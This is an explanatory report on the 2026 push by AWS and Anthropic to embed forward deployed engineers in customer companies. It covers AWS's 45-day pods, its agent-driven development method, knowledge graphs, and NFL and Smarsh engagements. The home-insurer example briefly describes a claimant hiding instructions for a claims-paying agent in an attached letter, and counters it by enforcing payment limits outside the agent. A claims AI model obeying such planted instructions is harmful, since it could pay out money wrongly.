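# AWS and Anthropic engineers inside customer companies: the 2026 effort to show that AI is worth its cost

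## The October 2026 report and what these engineers do

In 2026, several companies that sell artificial intelligence began sending software engineers to work inside their customers' businesses. These companies include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models. The engineers, known as forward deployed engineers (FDEs), work for the supplier and build systems with the customer's staff. Suppliers do this because many customers have bought access to capable models and then struggled to get useful work out of them, and a customer who sees no return may stop paying.

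On 16 October 2026, the technology news site TechRadar published *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, 2026). The article gives the two companies' purpose as "to prove AI is worth the investment", and its summary line says more broadly that "AI companies are focusing on FDEs".

The companies' announcements point to two separate efforts, though that headline could suggest one joint corps of engineers. Amazon did not mention Anthropic when it introduced the AWS unit on 30 June. Channel Dive, a trade publication, noted that AWS keeps its engineers in a business unit of its own, while Anthropic built a services arm with Wall Street backers. The two companies are close. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and describes AWS as Anthropic's primary cloud provider. They were still making joint announcements in December, but Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership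 to help even more organizations* (2026) is about products, such as a way to run Claude inside a customer's own data center.

Headlines on this subject also exaggerate a little. Hale (2026) covered the AWS unit on 1 July under the title *Amazon is spending billions on deploying engineers into customers*, but Amazon had put the investment at $1 billion the day before. The word "thousands" should therefore be read with some caution too.

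### What "thousands" can mean

A supplier that cites thousands of engineers may be counting its employees, people it plans to hire, or people it trains at other firms. AWS's figure combines current staff and future hires. Amazon's announcement gave no headcount; the figure comes from what AWS told the press. The Next Web (2026) reported that the unit would start with "thousands" of engineers, and Cloud Wars quoted AWS using the same word. Quartz (2026) reported that AWS would hire externally for some of the roles and move existing employees into others. The employees who move count toward the total but don't increase the number of engineers at AWS.

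Anthropic plans to train 10,000 "Frontier Deployed Engineers" in its Claude Frontier Academy by the end of 2027. Most of them will work for customers or consultancies rather than for Anthropic, so it is a considerable stretch to describe them as "deployed by" the company.

Consultancies make the count even harder. Caylent, a Californian firm, is an AWS partner (an independent company that sells and installs a supplier's products) and also runs a business unit dedicated to Anthropic. According to *AWS Star Caylent's FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026), Caylent has around 125 FDEs and wants to train another 200 of its architects and engineers for the role. Val Henderson, its chief executive, told Haranas that it would be easy to "slap an FDE title" on someone, but that Caylent looks hard at skills instead. Even so, Caylent could go from about 125 FDEs to about 325 without hiring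 anyone. If AWS and Anthropic both counted their partners' staff, the same Caylent engineer could appear in both totals.

Anthropic's Claude Corps does not belong in the count. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) described it as a $150 million fellowship that places 1,000 people at nonprofits for a year to coach staff in using Claude.

"Thousands" is a credible description of what the two companies intend, but the published figures do not establish that they had thousands of their own engineers working with customers in October 2026.

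### Where the job came from

Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments, armed forces and large businesses, invented the title "forward deployed engineer", but accounts differ on when. Fourth Age, a consultancy that works with Palantir's software, dates it to about two decades ago in *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* Hollands (2026) dates it to 2011 in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

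The reason for the job is clearer than its start date. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Palantir's early customers were intelligence and defense agencies, where even a demonstration could require weeks of security clearances and confidentiality agreements. Sending an engineer in solved an access problem as much as a technical one. The military term "forward-deployed" was also fairly literal, as Fourth Age recalls early employees working at forward operating bases and on ships.

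Those engineers took on more duties there over time, according to *The Dirty Secret of Forward Deployed Engineering* (Meurer, 2026), a talk by a former Palantir engineer who now works at the AI company Sierra. Around 2008 they mostly kept the customer's installation running. Meurer jokes about an email saying that someone has unplugged the machine again and the engineer must come in at two in the morning. By 2012 the software stayed up, but the customer's data was in 20 different places, and engineers had to connect them. One database might label a customer "customer_id" and another "account_id", and somebody who knew the business had to establish whether the two meant the same customer. By 2016 engineers were building applications on the connected data. Around 2020 Palantir had more customers than it could sensibly fly people out to, so engineers were also teaching customers to do the work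 themselves.

Each of these duties was added to the earlier ones, so two people with the same title may have done different work. Meurer claims that forward deployed engineering "doesn't exist" as a discipline. She thinks that in all its versions, the engineer is accountable to a particular customer for making the software work.

### How it differs from neighboring jobs

At Palantir, product engineers, or "Devs", worked on "one capability, many customers", while forward deployed engineers, or "Deltas", worked on "one customer, many capabilities". Deltas outnumbered software engineers until 2016, according to Orosz's article for software engineers, *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (2025). Rijo notes that Foundry, the platform Palantir launched that year, absorbed much of what the Deltas had built for single customers, and that many Deltas returned to product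 work as a result.

This contribution to the product is half of the role as Orosz defined it in 2025, in which an FDE alternates between the customer's team and the supplier's product team. In the talk *Forward Deployed Engineering 101*, Bai (2026), an Anthropic engineer who used to work at Palantir, says that behavior only one customer needs should stay in that customer's system, while anything more widely useful should in time move into the shared platform. A supplier that skips this step builds every application from scratch and then has to maintain them all. Bai asks his audience to imagine learning 55 separate code repositories. He considers this a legitimate business, but he calls it a development shop.

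Technical support is easier to separate. Support staff respond when a product already in use goes wrong, whereas an FDE usually arrives before there is anything to go wrong and builds it. (The engineer with the unplugged machine was admittedly doing something very like support.)

The distinction between FDEs and consultants is contested. Fourth Age argues that a strategy consultant presents a plan and leaves, while an IT consultant builds to a plan the customer has already fixed. An FDE, it argues, works out with the customer what the problem is, writes the code and is responsible for the result. Amazon draws a similar contrast, saying it structures its engagements around business results, "not billable hours". Rijo reports that OpenAI's FDEs write code directly on the customer's infrastructure, which the company's solutions architects (technical advisers to customers) rarely do.

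Fourth Age, Amazon and OpenAI all sell these engineers' services, and people with less to sell are more skeptical. Hollands admires Palantir's move but describes it as a renaming, in which the company gave its low-status solutions and integration engineers a title that good engineers would want. Orosz changed his view within a year. In 2025, the FDEs he spoke to at OpenAI and at the finance software company Ramp seemed to mix customer work with product work. By May 2026, he wrote in *The Pulse* that he expected the job to become indistinguishable from a consultant's. He took a Google Cloud advertisement for an "innovator-builder" to mean roughly a quarter coding, half integration and a quarter meetings. *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)* (Neely, 2026) summarizes an explainer in which McKinsey, itself a consultancy, concedes that the line between FDEs and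 consultants is still blurry.

Orosz's doubt is based on who employs the engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a separate company for them, and engineers who work apart from the people who build the model have less chance to change it. OpenAI (2026) describes its company as an extension of itself, which it controls and which stays close to its research and product teams. Amazon says that many of its FDEs also build AWS's own AI services. If that is true in practice, AWS's use of the job title is closer to its original meaning. When engineers' work with customers doesn't lead to changes in the product, "consultant who codes" seems a fair description, though such a consultant may still be exactly what the customer needs.

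### Why AI companies took it up

Bai says that whether a supplier needs FDEs depends on how complicated the product is and who is buying it. Software engineers can learn a complicated tool, and an office worker can configure a simple one. The need arises when a company with few developers, such as an oil and gas company, buys a platform that requires custom development. FDEs give that customer engineers it does not have to recruit or manage.

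General-purpose AI models fit Bai's difficult case well. The same model can summarize contracts, write code or answer customers, and a buyer may not know which to try first. Cloud Wars reports that Anthropic, when it announced its services company, named community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as organizations that lack the staff to build AI systems.

OpenAI set up its FDE team in early 2025, and others followed. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley sends engineers* (Fore, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Microsoft, Meta and Google had openings, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites data from the labor-market firm Lightcast showing that postings for the role from January to August 2026 were up more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, compared with 13% for technology jobs in general. The median advertised salary was above $188,000, compared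 with about $145,000 for a conventional software engineer. The growth started from a small base, and some of it will be existing jobs under a new name, because the data count job titles. Renaming explains the salary gap less easily, since employers do not usually pay an extra $43,000 for a new title.

### From pilot to production

These engineers mostly move AI agents from pilots into production. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps, such as looking up a record and then filling in a form. A pilot is a small trial that the business does not yet depend on. A system is in production once staff or customers use it in daily business.

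Suppose a home insurer wants an agent to handle water damage claims. For the pilot, an analyst collects 200 closed claims in a folder. The agent reads each claim, checks it against the policy, looks at the photographs and proposes a payment. In 180 cases, the proposal is close to what the human adjuster paid. Management is delighted and asks to have the agent running by spring.

The first problem is access to data. In the pilot the analyst had gathered everything by hand, but in daily business the agent must fetch the policy from one system, past claims from a second and the plumber's report from somebody's inbox. The systems may well list the same customer under different numbers, as Palantir's customers found. Someone has to write the connections between them, and an old system may have no convenient interface.

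An agent that settles claims needs more permissions than one that proposes payments, because it has to send money as well as read files. The insurer's security team must decide how large a payment the agent may make without a person's approval. It must also decide which files the agent may open, because claims contain bank details and sometimes medical information, and plan for a claimant who hides instructions to the agent in an attached letter.

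The analyst's 200 claims were already closed, but live claims bring exceptions. A policyholder may have died, a pipe may have burst in an upstairs apartment that another company insures, or a storm may bring in a month's claims in one night. Experienced adjusters handle these cases by habits that nobody has written down.

The pilot's score of 180 out of 200 is 90%. If the insurer handles 50,000 such claims a year, the same rate would mean 5,000 payments that an adjuster would have set differently, and the pilot results give little indication of which ones. The insurer therefore needs a test set that includes rare and expensive cases, and a rule for when the agent must hand a claim to a person. It will also have to run the tests again whenever it switches to a new model or rewrites its policies.

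The insurer has to keep a record of what the agent read, which version of the policy applied and who approved the decision, because a customer can dispute a refusal, or a regulator can ask for the reasons a year and a half later.

Finally, the adjusters' work has to change. The insurer pays for the agent and saves nothing if adjusters recheck every claim from the beginning, but the agent's mistakes reach customers if adjusters approve whatever appears on the screen. Somebody has to decide which claims adjusters still see and what they check, and managers can no longer judge them by the number of files they close. Henderson puts this part first. Caylent's engineers begin by asking why a customer's workflows are the way they are, and she says that projects which leave the workflows alone take longer.

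A stronger model would handle unusual claims better and could write much of the connecting code. The insurer would still have to decide who may send money and who is responsible for a wrongful refusal, and persuade its adjusters to work differently. Paul Farnsworth, president of the technology careers site Dice, described the same obstacle to Fore in general terms, saying that companies have powerful models but find it hard to connect them to their own data, systems and workflows.

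In OpenAI's outline of a typical engagement, embedded engineers first diagnose where AI could create the most value. They then choose a small number of workflows with the customer's managers, and design, build, test and deploy inside the organization. At the invented insurer, they might spend the first days beside the adjusters and pick only burst-pipe claims below a modest sum. They would connect the two systems those claims need and have the agent work alongside the adjusters for some weeks before it pays any claims.

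### The announcements of 2026

The main suppliers announced their programs within about two months of each other. *The Forward-Deployed Engineer Gap*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, puts the AWS and Microsoft announcements only two days apart. Orosz covered the May announcements as they came out.

- 4 May: Anthropic announced a services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.
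- 11 May: OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company.
- May: Google Cloud began hiring FDEs for a new AI organization within its sales operation.
- 30 June: AWS announced its $1 billion unit.
- 2 July: Microsoft introduced its Frontier Company.
- October: Anthropic set out its plan to train 10,000 engineers through the Claude Frontier Academy.
- 16 October: TechRadar published its report on AWS and Anthropic.
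- 2 December: AWS and Anthropic jointly announced new ways for customers to run Claude.

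## Amazon Web Services: a $1 billion unit of embedded engineers

AWS Forward Deployed Engineering, which AWS announced on 30 June 2026, is largely a reorganization of work AWS was already doing. Francessca Vasquez, AWS's vice president of frontier AI engineering and services, heads the unit. She told Channel Dive that AWS set up a machine learning lab in 2017, that the lab grew into the Generative AI Innovation Center in 2023, and that AWS is now folding the center's team into the new unit.

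The center gives the unit a track record of sorts. *Amazon's AWS launched a gen AI innovation lab for customers* (Kell, 2025) describes a global team of scientists, engineers and business strategists that started with $100 million from Amazon, which doubled the sum two years later. In two and a half years the team worked with well over 1,000 customers. AWS told Kell that more than 65% of the center's 2025 projects had gone into production, which its director, Sri Elaprolu, defined as live and producing value for the customer. Studies of AI pilots generally find much lower rates. Up to 35% of the projects had not reached production by December 2025, despite expert help from AWS.

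The main change in 2026 was in how AWS organized the work. Vasquez told CNBC, in remarks that Quartz quoted, that AWS was getting everybody "together in one business unit with a common rubric of deployment". According to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026), the engineers are an extension of AWS's core engineering and not a separate consulting unit. AWS also has a consulting arm, AWS Professional Services, which Vasquez has also led. It builds software with AI agents in much the same way and also works for fixed prices, so customers may find the two hard to tell apart.

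Taimur Rashid, a managing director in Vasquez's organization, said in CRN's *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead* that the staff include scientists from the Innovation Center and software engineers who built AWS's own services. Transfers and outside hires fill the other posts. Bensinger noted in his Reuters report on the launch that Amazon had cut more than 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October, so it was hiring for this unit while shrinking elsewhere.

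AWS has advertised for engineers who will work inside one large customer, write production software and stay responsible for it from prototype to full deployment. Another AWS advertisement is for a senior manager to lead 15 to 30 or more engineers (roughly three to five teams) across several customers.

R "Ray" Wang, Constellation's chief executive, responded to the launch by complaining about "fake FDEs" across the industry. In his view, a real FDE brings what a customer needs back into the product. AWS's job advertisement leaves some doubt about whether its engineers will do this, because the job includes creating reusable designs that help the rest of the FDE practice. Those designs could benefit the next customer without changing any AWS product.

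### What the $1 billion covers

Amazon did not say over what period it would spend the $1 billion, which Bensinger called an "initial" sum. Constellation Research reported that the money would go toward more engineers, market development funds (money for marketing and selling with partners), cash and credits, and allocations to partners. Julia Chen, who runs AWS's core partner programs, said in *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production* (Haranas, 2026) that it covers work done by AWS, by partners and by both together.

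At the median advertised salary of about $188,000, 2,000 engineers would cost about $376 million a year, so $1 billion would cover their salaries for about two years and eight months, before benefits, stock or travel. It would cover 5,000 salaries for just over a year. The sum therefore cannot be the full cost of employing thousands of people for long, particularly if part of it goes to credits and partners. AWS can afford more, as its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $46 billion, making $1 billion about two days' revenue.

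Press accounts also disagree about the headcount, which Amazon has not published. The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (2026) reports that the unit is starting with "thousands" of engineers, while Constellation Research wrote "hundreds". Bensinger reported that AWS "planned to have" thousands and gave no specifics. His account is probably the safest reading, because it fits both of the others if AWS began with hundreds and intends to reach thousands.

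### Choosing the work

Vasquez thinks pilots fail when they aren't tied to a real business workflow. She told Dotson (2026), in *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption*, that the work now means "taking a true business workflow end-to-end". At the invented home insurer, that would mean handling a burst-pipe claim from the first phone call to the payment. An agent that only summarizes the plumber's report would be much easier to build but would save much less.

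Kell's account of the Innovation Center describes how its engineers chose a project, and the new unit presumably inherited the process along with the staff. It began with a workshop of several hours for the customer's business leaders, technologists and the people who look after its data. Elaprolu said that in some companies these groups had never met to discuss the idea. The business side might want something the technology could not yet do, or the technologists might want an experiment that the business did not care about. Once they agreed on a problem, the team checked whether the data were good enough and accessible. The discussion then turned to what return to expect and by when.

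Managers at Cox Automotive, which owns Autotrader and Kelley Blue Book and is now a customer of the FDE unit, considered more than 57 ideas for AI agents and put only 20 into full production. In the summer of 2025, about 100 employees of Cox and AWS met at Cox's office and split into six teams to explore new agents. By December all six concepts were in pilot with Cox's customers, still some way from production.

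AWS says the unit suits organizations that are past experimenting, particularly in regulated industries, financial services and government. *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI* (Stevens, 2026) reports that by December 2026 AWS was also sending engineers into customers' laboratories to work on physical AI, which controls machines such as robots.

### The pod and its agents

AWS then sends a pod of five or six engineers, who work only for that customer during the engagement and use AI agents they build themselves. The pod sits with the customer's business, engineering and security teams, and the standard cycle is 45 days. Constellation Research reported that this follows a rule of thumb AWS calls "AI 45": 45 minutes to an idea, 45 hours to a prototype and 45 days for the engagement. The engagement can be longer or shorter, depending on the project.

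Agents write much of the software, under a method that AWS calls the AI-Driven Development Lifecycle, or AI-DLC. AWS's *AI-Driven Development Life Cycle* describes one loop that the team repeats for every task. The AI drafts a plan and asks about whatever is unclear, people correct and approve the plan, and only then does the AI carry it out. The work has three phases:

- Inception: the AI turns a business goal into detailed requirements, and the whole team goes through its questions and proposals together.
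- Construction: the AI proposes a design, code and tests, while the team settles the technical choices.
- Operations: the AI manages deployment and the computing infrastructure, with the team overseeing it.

Many software teams work in "sprints" of a few weeks. AI-DLC replaces these with "bolts" of hours or days. The AI also saves its plans and designs with the project's code, so work can resume in a later session.

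Suppose the insurer's goal is to pay small burst-pipe claims within a day. During inception, an agent might ask what should happen when the policyholder already has another claim open. An adjuster knows the answer and a security officer may have a view, so with both in the room the team can decide in minutes. During construction, an agent might propose writing the payment limit into the claims agent's instructions. An engineer should object and put the limit in the payment system, where the claims agent cannot exceed it even if a claimant's letter contains instructions to do so. In the last phase, the agents would prepare the release and the team would approve it.

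The method has become more elaborate since AWS introduced it. The 2026 release of *AI-Driven Development Lifecycle*, AWS Labs' free open-source version of the method, has five phases and 32 stages, with a check between each phase and the next.

In AWS's *Built from the inside out*, Vasquez describes in more detail who does what when the Professional Services arm uses the same method. Consultants write requirements in a structured form that both people and agents can read. They keep design standards and lessons from earlier projects in files that the agents consult. Each consultant gives well-defined tasks to several agents at once, and the agents test and correct their code before anyone looks at it. Low-stakes decisions go ahead without approval, which makes it important to judge correctly which decisions are low-stakes. At an insurer, for example, an engineer might see no harm in rewording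 a letter when the change matters a good deal to a regulator.

### How much faster the method is

AWS's most striking evidence comes from one of its own teams, which worked on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models. AWS's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* (2026) reports that six engineers finished a project in 76 days that planners had estimated would take 30 developers 12 to 18 months. That is about 15 person-months instead of 360 to 540, which would be a 24- to 36-fold saving in labor. AWS puts the overall productivity gain much lower, at 4.5 times, and at more than 10 times in some cases.

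The larger figure compares a result with a forecast, and forecasts of software projects are a poor baseline. The engineers were also working on their own employer's system, with colleagues who could answer questions about it. A pod that arrives at a bank has to learn the bank's systems first. The Bedrock team's 76 days is also well over 45. Some evidence comes from outside Amazon, though it concerns the Professional Services arm. Matt McKeever, a technology chief at LexisNexis, credited AWS's agents with speeding up code delivery by 60% on one project, a useful gain but a far smaller one.

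Liguori (2026) explained in *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, a talk about Amazon's own teams, that when agents write software faster, review and decision-making become the slow parts. In a pilot with 50 teams, gains were stronger where people deliberately changed how they worked. This seems likely to hold even more at a customer, where the pod's agents may write the connection to the insurer's payment system in an afternoon, but the committee that must approve it may meet once a month.

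### Handing the system over

The customer's own engineers are meant to take over gradually during the engagement. In Amazon's terms, they begin as observers, become co-builders and end as "autonomous operators". If the three stages split a 45-day cycle equally, each would last 15 days. That seems short for learning to run a system that makes payments, although engineers who already know the company's data have a head start.

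When the pod leaves, the customer keeps the working system, documents that explain its design, and runbooks, which are written instructions for operating and repairing it. The pod also trains employees to help their colleagues. The agents stay too, and Vasquez told CIO Dive that AWS wants them to keep running in the business for the long term.

Brian Mitchell, an AWS director, told Constellation Research that each customer would have an exit strategy and be able to carry out projects alone. Constellation Research also reported that the engineers would probably stay to work on further uses. Both can be true, since a company that can run its first system may still want help building a second. But engineers may leave after 45 days less often than the standard cycle suggests.

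Vasquez told Bensinger that, to measure success, AWS would look at how quickly customers develop a new product or learn new skills. Speed is easy to measure but an incomplete test. Elaprolu had warned Kell that a company can put a system into production and still lose the entire expected return if too few people use it.

### The knowledge graph

The pod also installs a knowledge graph in the customer's AWS account. The graph maps the things a business deals with and how they relate, such as which person holds an insurance policy and which house it covers. Mitchell said AWS intended to include this kind of business context in "probably almost all" of its engagements. The graph is meant to solve the problem of mismatched customer records, which Palantir's engineers encountered years earlier.

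The AWS product for this is AWS Context. *AWS and the End of the Naive Agent* (Shimmin, 2026), an analysis for the research and advisory firm Futurum, describes how the software examines a company's databases and documents and infers what they contain, how they connect and which business rules apply. The software can link a customer record in one database to a transaction log in another and to a contract stored as a PDF. The data stay where they are, according to *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data* (Lagonsin, 2026), and a graph holds the connections between them.

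Inference alone will get some of these connections wrong, and some questions have no answer in the data. Shimmin's example is "net revenue", which sales and accounting departments may define differently. No algorithm can determine which definition is right, because the company has to decide. A companion tool, the Context Ontology Accelerator, finds such contradictions and presents them to employees who know the business, who choose a definition before agents may rely on it. (An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a business and the relations allowed between them.) At the insurer, somebody would have to decide whether a "closed" claim is one the company has paid or one the customer can no longer dispute.

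An agent without such a graph often has to guess how tables fit together when it writes a database query. If it guesses wrongly, the query may still run and return a plausible number. With AWS Context, the agent first searches the graph for approved definitions and connections. The search uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, so both AWS's own agents and those that use Claude or OpenAI's models can search the graph. The search takes account of the agent's identity and permissions, so a claims agent should find the policy and the plumber's report but not another policyholder's medical file. Businesses can also trace an agent's answer back to the source data, which would help the insurer when a regulator asks about a refused claim.

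Amazon built the product from technology behind Amazon Quick, its AI assistant for office work. Amazon told Shimmin that retrieval in Quick became 29 percentage points more accurate and used a tenth as many tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for. Those results come from Amazon's internal teams. A company that has never agreed on what its own terms mean will have to do much of the curation before it sees similar results.

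The customer keeps the graph. According to Shimmin, AWS Context can export it to Apache Iceberg, an open format for large tables, so the customer could query it with another company's software. Shimmin thinks this answers the fear that a supplier will keep a company from taking its business rules elsewhere. It is only a partial answer because, as Shimmin also says, AWS wants to own the layer that governs how agents use the data.

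The exported tables also do not include the AWS search service or the agents that depend on it, so a customer who left AWS would have to rebuild both.

In June, AWS's *Context intelligence for your data and AI agents at scale* described the product as "coming soon". AWS made it generally available only at the start of December, after the engineers had started work. Creating and storing graphs is free for the AWS data services it supports. Pods in the first five months presumably used a preview version or built the equivalent themselves.

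### "Days" and the 45-day cycle

Amazon's launch announcement promised to compress deployments "from months to days", but the standard cycle is 45 days. In November Chen told Haranas that AWS expected engagements by its own engineers and by partners "to reach production between 45 and 90 days", or about one and a half to three months.

The promise makes more sense for parts of the work. A bolt takes hours or days, and 45 working hours for a prototype is little more than a week. But customers could already get prototypes. They lacked a system in production, and Chen's figure is the relevant one for that.

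The Innovation Center's record also makes the 45-day cycle look less novel. Kell reported that when the center opened in 2023, a project could take six to eight weeks (42 to 56 days) to reach production. By the end of 2025, it could take as little as 45 days. AWS's target for 2026 is therefore about what its engineers sometimes managed three years earlier. The projects have probably become harder, since a group of agents that runs a whole business process is more demanding than a chatbot. If so, the engineers now do more in 45 days, but the published figures do not show how much more.

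Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology, a large AWS partner, told Haranas that 45 to 90 days was possible because customers have made the big decisions, such as which model to use and where to run it, before the engineers arrive. The wait is likely to be longer if counted from a company's first meeting about the project.

### How many customers the unit could serve

The length of an engagement largely determines how many customers AWS can reach. AWS has published neither the unit's headcount nor its number of engagements, so the following figures are an illustration. If the unit had 2,000 engineers, all working in pods averaging 5.5 people, it would have about 364 pods. If every pod started a new engagement the day after finishing the last, each could complete about 8.1 engagements a year at 45 days each (365 ÷ 45), and the unit could complete about 2,950. At 90 days each, the unit could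 complete about 1,475.

| Engineers | Pods of 5.5 | Engagements a year at 45 days | Engagements a year at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 55 | 440 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 1,475 | 735 |
| 2,000 | 364 | 2,950 | 1,475 |
| 5,000 | 909 | 7,375 | 3,685 |

The unit could therefore serve a few hundred large companies with "hundreds" of engineers, or several thousand with "thousands". By comparison, the Innovation Center has had at least 1,000 customers in two and a half years, or at least 400 a year.

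Real totals would be lower than those in the table because engineers take vacations and wait for contracts, and some of the headcount will be managers. If pods were busy three quarters of the time, 2,000 engineers would complete about 1,100 engagements a year, at 90 days each. If 65% of those reached production, as at the Innovation Center in 2025, about 720 systems would go live. The number of customers would be even smaller, because some would keep their pod for a second project.

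Channel Dive, CIO Dive, Quartz and The Next Web all describe pods of five or six engineers, whereas Bensinger wrote of "five to six pods of engineers". The first version is almost certainly correct. If every customer instead received five or six pods, the totals would fall by more than four fifths.

### Extending the work through partners

AWS does not expect to meet the demand alone. Ruba Borno, who heads its work with partners, said there was "absolutely more demand than supply" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS’ $1B FDE Push*). Vasquez expects most customers to want a pod that mixes AWS engineers with a partner's. If half of every pod came from partners, the same 2,000 AWS engineers could staff twice as many pods.

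Some partners have already supplied FDEs. The chief executive of Intuitive.AI, a New Jersey firm, told Haranas that it had deployed about 42 in one month, enough for seven or eight pods. Haranas counted about 125 FDEs at Caylent, enough for about 23 pods.

In June, Vasquez could only "envision" partner-led engagements, saying, "I don't think we're fully there yet." AWS has since introduced them. In *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*, Pinapala describes dedicated teams of engineers with AWS credentials at consulting partners and repeats the promise of "days, not months."

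The credentials date from October 2026 and belong to individual engineers. AWS offers them through Skill Builder, its training site, in three subjects:

- Ground covers a customer's data and systems, and the business context that agents need.
- Orchestrate covers building dependable agents, including their tools, their identities and how they recover from failures.
- Prove covers testing and monitoring agents, security, and keeping people in control.

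Each subject has two levels, Validated and Advanced. Candidates have to complete practical work in computing environments that AWS provides, not just finish a course or a multiple-choice test. AWS says it holds its own FDE teams to the same standard. Employers can give out the FDE title freely, so it matters that practical tests should be harder to pass on vocabulary alone, though the tests can't measure how well an engineer will get on with a customer's adjusters.

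The FDE Competency is a credential for whole firms. AWS announced it on 29 November at the start of re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas, and *AWS' 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026* (Haranas, 2026) listed it among the main launches for partners. To apply, a firm must be in the Advanced or Premier tier of AWS's partner network and already hold two other AWS competencies, one in data and one in AI. AWS had expanded the AI competency a year earlier to cover agents, with 60 approved partners in the new categories (AWS, 2025).

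An applicant must also have a dedicated FDE practice with credentialed engineers, a record of engagements with AWS customers and a repeatable way of working. Chen told Haranas that AWS wants to see a reusable "harness" as well, meaning software that the partner owns and takes from one customer to the next. It includes industry ontologies, tests for agents, and tools for connecting and running them. With it, a partner that has built a claims agent for one insurer would not have to start over at the second. AWS has automated much of the application review, which Chen said cuts processing time by 70%.

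The competency appeals to partners partly for financial reasons. Bushman, whose firm plans to apply, said it "unlocks funding mechanisms" and brings in projects that AWS leads. The requirements Chen described cover a partner's staff, tools and experience, but not a minimum return for its customers. From 2027, AWS will base partners' incentive payments on the AWS revenue they generate.

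## Two customers: the National Football League and Smarsh

Two engagements have fairly detailed public accounts. AWS's own staff worked with the National Football League (NFL) on products for fans, and Caylent's engineers changed how Smarsh, a software company, develops its products. The NFL account includes many technical figures but almost no business ones. The Smarsh account includes a dollar figure, but nobody has published the calculation behind it.

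### Who built the NFL's products

When Amazon launched its unit in June 2026, Gary Brantley, the NFL's chief information officer, said that AWS's embedded engineers had helped the league launch new products "in just weeks". He named two, Fantasy AI and NFL IQ. Fantasy AI gives advice on fantasy football, a game in which fans pick teams of real players and score points based on how those players perform. NFL IQ is a section of the league's website about the offseason, when teams sign and draft players.

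Both products came out before the unit existed. The NFL named the Generative AI Innovation Center as its collaborator in its launch notice for Fantasy AI. Brantley's description is defensible because the center's team is now part of the unit. But the project is evidence of what the center could do in 2025, so it doesn't show what the $1 billion has bought.

The engineers' part in NFL IQ is harder to establish. The NFL (2026) announced it on 2 March as "Built by the NFL Next Gen Stats team", the group that runs the league's player-tracking data, and said it runs on Amazon Quick. AWS's *How NFL Next Gen Stats Built the NFL IQ AI Assistant* also credits the league's staff and mentions no embedded engineers. The engineers may well have helped, as Brantley said, but neither account describes what they did.

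### Fantasy AI in eight weeks

Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025 -NFL Fantasy AI* contains a transcript of a talk by three people who worked on the assistant: Michael Butler and Henry Wang of the Innovation Center, and Mike Band, who manages research and analytics at Next Gen Stats. Band said that Butler's team approached the league in June 2025, two months before the season. The league had an idea but no design or list of requirements. Eight weeks later, subscribers to NFL+ Premium, a paid service, could use the product.

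The eight weeks, somewhat longer than the new unit's standard 45-day cycle, included approval by the league's lawyers and its AI council. The league also wanted the assistant to refuse betting questions, because bad advice on a bet could make the league liable. The speakers did not give the size of the full team, so there is no way to work out how much labor the project took.

A fan might ask which of two quarterbacks to start on Sunday. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, chooses which statistics, projections and injury news to look up and fetches them. It repeats these steps until it has enough information to answer.

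The engineers spent much of their time making the league's data usable. Next Gen Stats has hundreds of data fields, and their meaning depends on context. "Snaps", for example, can refer to a number of plays or to a player's share of them. The engineers asked the league's analysts which data they use for each kind of question. They then prompted a model to define each field from its name alone and used a larger model to grade the definitions. This produced a compact dictionary that reduced the tokens the agent used at the start of a question by 70%. The dictionary does a small part of the job of the knowledge graphs that AWS's pods now install.

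Butler admitted that the first set of tools was a mistake. The team had written a separate tool for each use it expected, and an agent told to be thorough made dozens of calls to them. Six tools for player projections, for instance, gave fragmented answers. The engineers replaced such groups with broader tools that could return several kinds of data at once.

Another problem was the number of tokens the agent used. When someone asked it for the best wide receiver to pick up in week 10, it gave a good answer that passed every check, but it used 1.3 million tokens. It had looked up every wide receiver in the league, when a fantasy player would consider five or ten. That would have made the system far too expensive to run on a busy Sunday. The team noticed only because it had added software that recorded what the agent did at each step. The team then limited how much data the agent could request.

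For those Sundays, the engineers added a second model that took over when Bedrock lacked the capacity to handle a request. Butler said this reduced rejections for lack of capacity by 90% on launch day, though he expected to replace the arrangement later. The system also stored the two most recent large results so that the agent did not have to process them again for a follow-up question. This doubled the number of requests the system could handle and reduced costs by 45%.

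These percentages compare the system with its own earlier versions, and the speakers gave few of the underlying amounts. They are good evidence that the engineers solved real production problems, but they don't show how the league's staff would have done alone. According to AWS, Band's group had launched an earlier fan product, a dashboard called Combine IQ, after six weeks of development. A dashboard is much simpler than an agent, but the NFL could already launch a product in weeks.

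### What NFL IQ does

NFL IQ began as a set of interactive dashboards. One shows each of the 32 teams' needs, likely lineup, draft picks and room under the salary cap. Others track players who are free to change teams, and college players' results at the Combine, the league's annual tryout for draft prospects.

In April the league added a chat feature, Ask NFL IQ, for fans who do not know which chart holds the answer. A fan can ask who the next best fit would be if another team drafts the player they want. SiliconANGLE's *How the NFL is using Amazon Quick to humanize the offseason* (2026) reports that the feature draws on more than 20 of the league's data sources. Keegan Abdoo of Next Gen Stats told AWS that the team had added sources gradually to check that the model used each one well.

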